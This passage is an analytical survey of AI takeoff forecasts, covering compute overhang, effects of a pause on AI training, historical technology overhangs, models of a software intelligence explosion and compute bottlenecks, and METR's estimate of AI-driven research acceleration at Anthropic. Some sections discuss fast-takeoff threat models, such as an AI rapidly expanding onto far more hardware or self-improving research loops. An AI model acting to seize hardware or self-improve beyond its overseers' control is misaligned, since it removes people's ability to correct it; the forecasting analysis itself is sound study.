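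This calculation undermines Shulman and Sandberg's reassuring case. They expected an early AGI to leave little spare hardware because it would occupy the largest machine available. That is true if running the AGI takes the whole machine, but if only training does, the machine becomes free when training ends. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses the term "training/inference asymmetry" for the number of AI researchers a developer can run at that point. An overhang of copies is therefore possible even if compute was the bottleneck all along, and the argument doesn't depend on the software arriving decades after the hardware.

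However, the number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If a model does AGI-level work only by reasoning at great length or trying many solutions, and so needs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the same hardware runs 116 copies. Current use is moving in this direction. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes software engineers who can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year, because they keep many AI agents working at once.

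A high running cost might only postpone the overhang. Newman says the major American laboratories have been cutting the cost of a given level of capability 10-fold a year. If better software alone kept up that rate, 116 copies would become 116,000 in three years on the same chips. That takeoff would be much slower than one in which all 116,000 copies started work in the same week.

### Whether the hardware is idle, and who can get it

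Newman thinks the AI boom began with an overhang. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Vast amounts of text existed in digital form, and most office work had moved to computers. He says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

But the chip industry took years to achieve that growth, because companies had to design new chips, convert factories and build data centres. Spare factory capacity allows very fast growth, but not as fast as a stock of finished chips that a developer can switch over in a week.

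By spring 2026, Newman saw a shortage instead. Capacity was doubling every seven months, but demand was growing faster, mainly because of agents. Rents for Nvidia's H100, a four-year-old chip, had begun to soar after falling for years. Newman cites a forecast that AI would use most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. He also reports a common expectation that AI will use most advanced chipmaking by 2030, after which capacity cannot keep growing at its current rate. (Doubling every seven months would have given about 170-fold growth since the start of 2022, so either capacity grew faster at first or one of his two figures is wrong.)

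Few chips sit idle during a shortage, but chips already in use can still be diverted. If an AGI can do work worth $50 an hour on one chip, its owner can outbid every customer for whom an hour on that chip is worth less. Long contracts would slow this down, and so would large data centre owners with AI projects of their own. But a developer doesn't have to outbid anyone for the cluster it has just used to train the model.

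### Christiano's reply

A more basic objection is that something slightly worse than AGI will already be using the hardware when AGI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the general argument that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, and people would already be spending heavily on chips to run it. Christiano therefore expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

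Readers of Bostrom's book made much the same point about hardware in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, the notes and discussion of an online reading group. One participant asked why, if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, the project wouldn't already be using a lot of it. Another suggested that less capable systems might be unable to use the extra resources, but admitted that someone would still have to explain why the ability to use them appears so suddenly.

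In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's essay and the conversation that followed, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but thought this might not matter. He gave three examples. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, an earlier version almost did, but it produced no useful power. AlphaGo used few new ideas and still broke the trend in computer Go. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but nothing like 10% of their impact. So the slightly worse AI may exist and still not lead a board to spend $100 million on scaling up.

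The disagreement is about how much more useful work a chip would do running AGI than running existing models. If existing models do 80% as much useful work per chip as AGI would, replacing them with AGI raises total output only 1.25-fold. If they do 1% as much, because they lack some ability that most valuable work requires, the switch raises output 100-fold, even though every chip was already in use.

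The 2026 hardware shortage supports Christiano, because systems short of AGI did absorb the hardware, and companies spent enormous sums without waiting for a finished AGI. The shortage is weaker evidence about the size of any later jump, since a better model could use the same fully occupied chips far more productively. Yudkowsky's examples show that such jumps are possible, but his chimpanzee example differs from AI development, where investors fund small improvements in usefulness every few months.

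### Whether more copies mean faster progress

Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for late software also creates a problem for their conclusion. If AI research consists of steps that must happen in order, and adding people hardly speeds it up, then adding 116,000 copies may not speed it up much either. Faster copies would help more, because they could finish the thinking in each step sooner, but they would still have to wait for experiments. Those experiments would also compete with the copies for chips. How much progress AI researchers could make with a fixed stock of chips is a separate dispute.

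Yudkowsky's version relied less on running many copies of an AI. He expected more from a single larger mind than from many smaller ones, because four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

With present methods, though, a developer can't enlarge a trained network just by connecting more chips, but has to train a bigger one, which takes months. In 2008, a commenter on *Hard takeoff* guessed that an AI would consist mostly of learned coefficients and connections, with a small original program, which is a fair description of current models. Extra hardware can still let an existing model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times.

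### The case for building sooner

In a 2023 statement of its plans for AGI, OpenAI argued that building AGI sooner would probably make takeoff slower, because less spare compute would have built up. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment, and society more time to adapt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a sympathetic reconstruction by two outsiders, interprets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as meaning a takeoff that is both slow and free of sudden jumps.

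The argument assumes that the supply of chips grows whatever OpenAI does. By early 2024 Altman was trying to raise money for new chip factories, reportedly as much as $7 trillion, and critics said this would add to the hardware he had warned about. His defenders could reasonably answer that chips put straight into use never pile up, and that developers learn from each larger system. That addresses idle chips, but more chips still mean a larger jump when finishing a model frees its training cluster, or when a new algorithm makes all the existing chips more productive.

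The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, rejects the whole argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI argues that even an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs. It sees plenty of room for improvement, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. MIRI also makes the point about training hardware.

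MIRI's main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers intend, which has little to do with hardware. MIRI doesn't believe that building stronger systems as early as possible will teach researchers how. Someone who expects researchers to learn mostly from experiments on capable models will find this less persuasive. But OpenAI's argument depends on researchers learning this way as well as on the claim about overhang, because a smoother takeoff is only safer if people use the extra time well.

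### What a pause would do

An overhang grows when AI training stops but chip production continues, so delay alone does not create one. If chipmaking and AI research both stopped for twenty years and then resumed, takeoff would be no faster than without the pause.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year in total computing power, software efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and the largest training run always uses the same share of the chips for the same length of time. Effective compute then grows 7.8-fold a year. Now suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years, and software research stops too. The chip stock grows 6.8-fold in the meantime, so the first training run after the ban can be 6.8 times as large as the last one before it. At the earlier growth rate, that increase in effective compute would have taken about 11 months. The pause therefore delays AI progress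 by about 13 months rather than 24, but 11 months of progress arrive in one step.

The result is quite different if governments limit chip production as well:

| Chip production during the two-year pause | Growth in the chip stock | Normal progress available at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 6.8-fold | 11 months |
| Stays at its starting rate | 2.9-fold | 6 months |
| Stops | None | None |

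If software research continued at full speed during the pause, the first large run afterwards could catch up completely. Research seems unlikely to keep that pace, because researchers could not test their ideas at large scale. The number of copies would also grow less than the chip stock. If developers divided a 6.8-fold increase in training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, each copy would need 2.6 times as much compute to run, and the cluster could run only 2.6 times as many copies.

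### Overhangs in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases where something external, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress in a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. He found no clear case in several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress.

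Heninger's closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and little happened until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and that year a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose rapidly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the earlier trend. Few people had much reason to spend money on fast cars, and Heninger thinks somebody would have tried a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

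Progress in fibre-optic cables came closer to the expected pattern of a pause followed by rapid catch-up, but the pause had a technical cause. Engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work. Heninger set this case aside because he was studying pauses that policy might cause. It is a better precedent for the original argument, in which a missing idea holds up progress, although his account doesn't show that spare hardware produced the catch-up.

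Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that a government has banned. Demand for the input also falls, so it improves more slowly. This last reason has become stronger since 2023, because AI companies now buy so much of the world's chip production. But a ban on training would leave people free to run existing models, and demand from agents alone was already causing a shortage, so chipmakers might keep expanding.

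A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may differ from most technologies, where the bottleneck is usually research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. The bottleneck in AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. How much this matters depends on the share of progress that comes from compute. In the example above, compute alone recovers a little under half of the lost time.

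In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion of Heninger's article, one commenter proposed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 as another precedent. The treaty limited warships between the wars while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built carriers very quickly. Heninger found a possible overhang for the US Navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then convinced him that the data were unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of 10. Countries at war also build more ships whether or not a treaty has previously limited them.

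Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. His search is a good reason not to assume rapid catch-up by default. It is weaker evidence that catch-up won't happen, because he describes only a handful of pauses with external causes, and one of them ended in a burst of progress.

### An overhang inside OpenAI?

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly in 2026. The LessWrong user gw hypothesizes that this happened because delayed research was applied to unused compute. If so, there was a small overhang inside one company, and its cause was technical, as with the fibre-optic cables.

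OpenAI could have had spare compute even in a year of shortage. Newman notes that Altman's earlier data-centre deals had secured the company plenty of capacity, and OpenAI could also have moved chips to pretraining from other work. If gw is right, the overhang produced a sharp break in pretraining loss but none in broader measures of capability. That is roughly what one would expect from Christiano's reply, since OpenAI had spent those two years improving its models in other ways, above all through reinforcement learning.

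## Whether software could improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips

When developers already use nearly every chip, as they did in 2026, the existing stock can do more only as fast as software improves. At recent rates, the number of AGI copies would grow a thousandfold in about three years, but this might take months if the copies sped up software research. How much an overhang matters therefore depends on how fast AI researchers could improve software without waiting for more chips.

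Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which updated Cotra's, covered growing spending on chips, better chip designs, better software, and AI gradually taking over research. His later work concentrates on software, because a new algorithm can spread in days while a chip factory takes years to build. AI improves the software, which lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Davidson uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating this way while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

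### Returns to software research

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe the strength of this feedback with r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, so the workforce grows in step with software efficiency. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, the workforce also doubles each time, so every doubling of effort takes equally long. If r is 2, the workforce quadruples and the next doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

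Davidson and Houlden's own version allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and sharing a fixed supply of chips:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The doubling time is how long software takes to become twice as good, and p measures how much adding AI researchers speeds up research. At the median estimate of p, 0.3, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last if r is 0.4, 3% less time if r is 1.2, and 14% less if r is 3.6.

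Those three values are their median and the ends of their range. They started from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled this because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware to find ideas for. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because improvements should get harder to find.

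The median estimate of r is too close to 1 to support much confidence that progress would accelerate. For the first adjustment, experiments with small models suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The estimate uses 2, but using 1.7 instead, with everything else unchanged, gives an r of 1.02.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used a simpler method, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. They assumed that both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1, without allowing for AI becoming more capable. With Ho's best guess of 10-fold yearly software progress, the same calculation gives log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1.

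To get from r to a forecast, Davidson and Houlden imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that software could then improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Sampling from these ranges, they found about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of overall AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, or a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute.

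In the median case, most of this acceleration comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software nears its limits, so an r of 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits. With median values and limits ten orders of magnitude away, the pace peaks only about 15% above the initial speed-up, though three years of progress still fit into about eleven months. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on how much a sudden abundance of researchers would speed up work on the same chips, and critics think the effect would be small.

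### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Better planning can get more out of each experiment, but past some point additional researchers wait for the same machines. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further improvement needs more experiments. On a fixed stock of chips, progress would therefore slow, however many AI researchers there were.

Davidson gives a mathematical version of this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses a formula that economists apply to production, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

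Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The pace of software progress, Y, can be modelled as Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is the compute for experiments, L is the research labour, and all three are set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is about 5.7 times today's pace when ρ is −0.4, and 32 times when ρ is −0.2. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling as labour grows.

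The table gives the pace of software progress, relative to today's, for several increases in labour with compute held fixed:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The value of ρ hardly affects the speed-up from a 10-fold increase in labour. With a 900-fold increase, which is Davidson and Houlden's 30 copies times 30-fold speed, the speed-up could be about 5-fold or 30-fold, depending on ρ.

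Critics at Epoch AI used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. They argued that an explosion would stall before software efficiency had improved even 10-fold, but said nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how much research output extra labour can add, whereas there is no such ceiling if σ is above 1 and they are substitutes.

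The first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and compute, implying that one can easily replace the other. As compute got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

The second model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use staff instead. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

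The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the scarce input is calculation or large experiments. The data provide little evidence about which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the fraction wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant. But the assumption also means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and estimating the second model requires that number to vary.

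### Davidson's and Greenblatt's replies

Davidson thinks evidence from manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold in the manufacturing studies, so applying their results to AI research means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. The studies also measured only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Over longer periods, economists find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, which fast-thinking AIs might do for research in weeks.

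Davidson also points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. A critic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer of those over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, but software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the extreme result in Whitfill and Wu's second model, since hiring more researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments if researchers and experiments were perfect complements. It doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck.

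Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a low ceiling on the speed of progress implausible. He doubts that progress would stay below ten times today's pace even with trillions of superintelligent researchers. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a critic could accept the low ceiling. In April 2025 he estimated a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

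Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, with the observation that enough AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute completely. This shows that the formula fails in the limit, but it doesn't help when the stock of chips is fixed, because the AIs would need far more chips to do the arithmetic this way than a computer needs to do it directly.

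His other argument, made with the forecaster Eli Lifland, is a thought experiment about how much slower AI progress would be if companies had a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking a thirtieth as fast. Davidson and Houlden suggest that if progress would be much slower, the opposite change might make it much faster. But someone who believes in the bottleneck would also expect a big slowdown. With ρ at −0.4, dividing labour by 900 slows research almost 190-fold, while multiplying it by 900 speeds it up less than 5-fold. The thought experiment therefore supports a large speed-up only if there is some reason to think that companies are still far from the point where extra labour stops being useful.

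### If new methods need larger training runs

A separate problem is that some innovations, such as the Transformer, yield larger efficiency gains when models are trained with more compute. If part of the measured gain in software efficiency came from growth in training compute, then the estimate of r is too high for a world in which compute stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, so automated research would produce ideas that no existing machine could exploit. They also suggest how software might still improve on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their computers kept growing, and without that growth they might look for methods that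 work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

Davidson accepted in November 2026 that the objection lowers r, but argued that the effect is probably small. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the usual method shows an algorithmic gain of about 3.3 times (he rounds it to 3). To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

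The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. The 2025 algorithms already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage doesn't count as new progress, though all of it would count in a comparison with 2012 methods.

Even so, a drop from 3.3 to 2.5 matters if r is near the threshold. It cuts the number of doublings by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.3 to 1. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a larger deduction for fixed hardware. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the real figures.

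### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

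METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

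METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to Davidson's dispute with his critics.

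Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The growth of training compute did not speed up, so a doubling would require software progress to be perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers' productivity must then rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She put the current figure higher, at about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally reported a 12-fold gain.

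Cotra's calculation assumes ρ = 0. If ρ were −0.4, speeding up software progress two- to threefold would take 5 to 22 times the labour, which is not obviously impossible either. That speed-up is below the 5.7-fold ceiling, so achieving it would not show whether the ceiling exists.

### How much of the speed-up came from research compute

Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed during this period. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them.

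He uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of compute doesn't change with how much the company uses, the company does best to use K times as much compute for research. Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase in progress and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a language model, reports that this split attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and 36 to research compute.

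The split depends on the assumption about cost, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. A company that wants more compute for research has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. The AI agents need chips too, and Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If each doubling of research compute also doubled the cost of the next unit, AI would account for about 62 points in the same model and compute for 18.

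Tadepalli also has no data on how much compute Anthropic moved into research, and infers the amount from what would have been sensible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That increase could have paid for much larger experiments, but the total includes the cost of serving customers, and steady growth would not by itself explain an acceleration.

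If he is right, AI has raised researchers' productivity less than Cotra supposed. A 2.5-fold gain in productivity would make software progress 2.5 times as fast if compute also grew 2.5-fold, but only 1.7 times as fast on fixed chips. A smaller productivity gain fits better with Greenblatt's view in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he called even a fourfold speed-up of employees' work very unlikely for an earlier Anthropic model. METR's finding about bottlenecks would also mean something different. Anthropic may expect no shortage of compute for experiments because it expects to get more chips.

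### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research (which they put at 1), the percentage gain in research productivity from a small rise in AI capability, and the gain in capability from better software (which they put at 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch's index). Each point on the index, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

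Cunningham and colleagues then made a generous estimate of the actual productivity gain per point. Anthropic's models rose 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If AI's effect on productivity went from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose about 9% with each point. They concluded that progress was not yet self-sustaining, although they expected the gain per point to keep rising.

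They also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt, while people kept finding more. If this holds for AI research generally, running thousands more copies of such agents would add less than the CES formula implies, even with plenty of chips for experiments.

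The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and growth in research inputs is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a gain of 9% a point would meet. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate of AI's effect on productivity is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, too little to meet either threshold.
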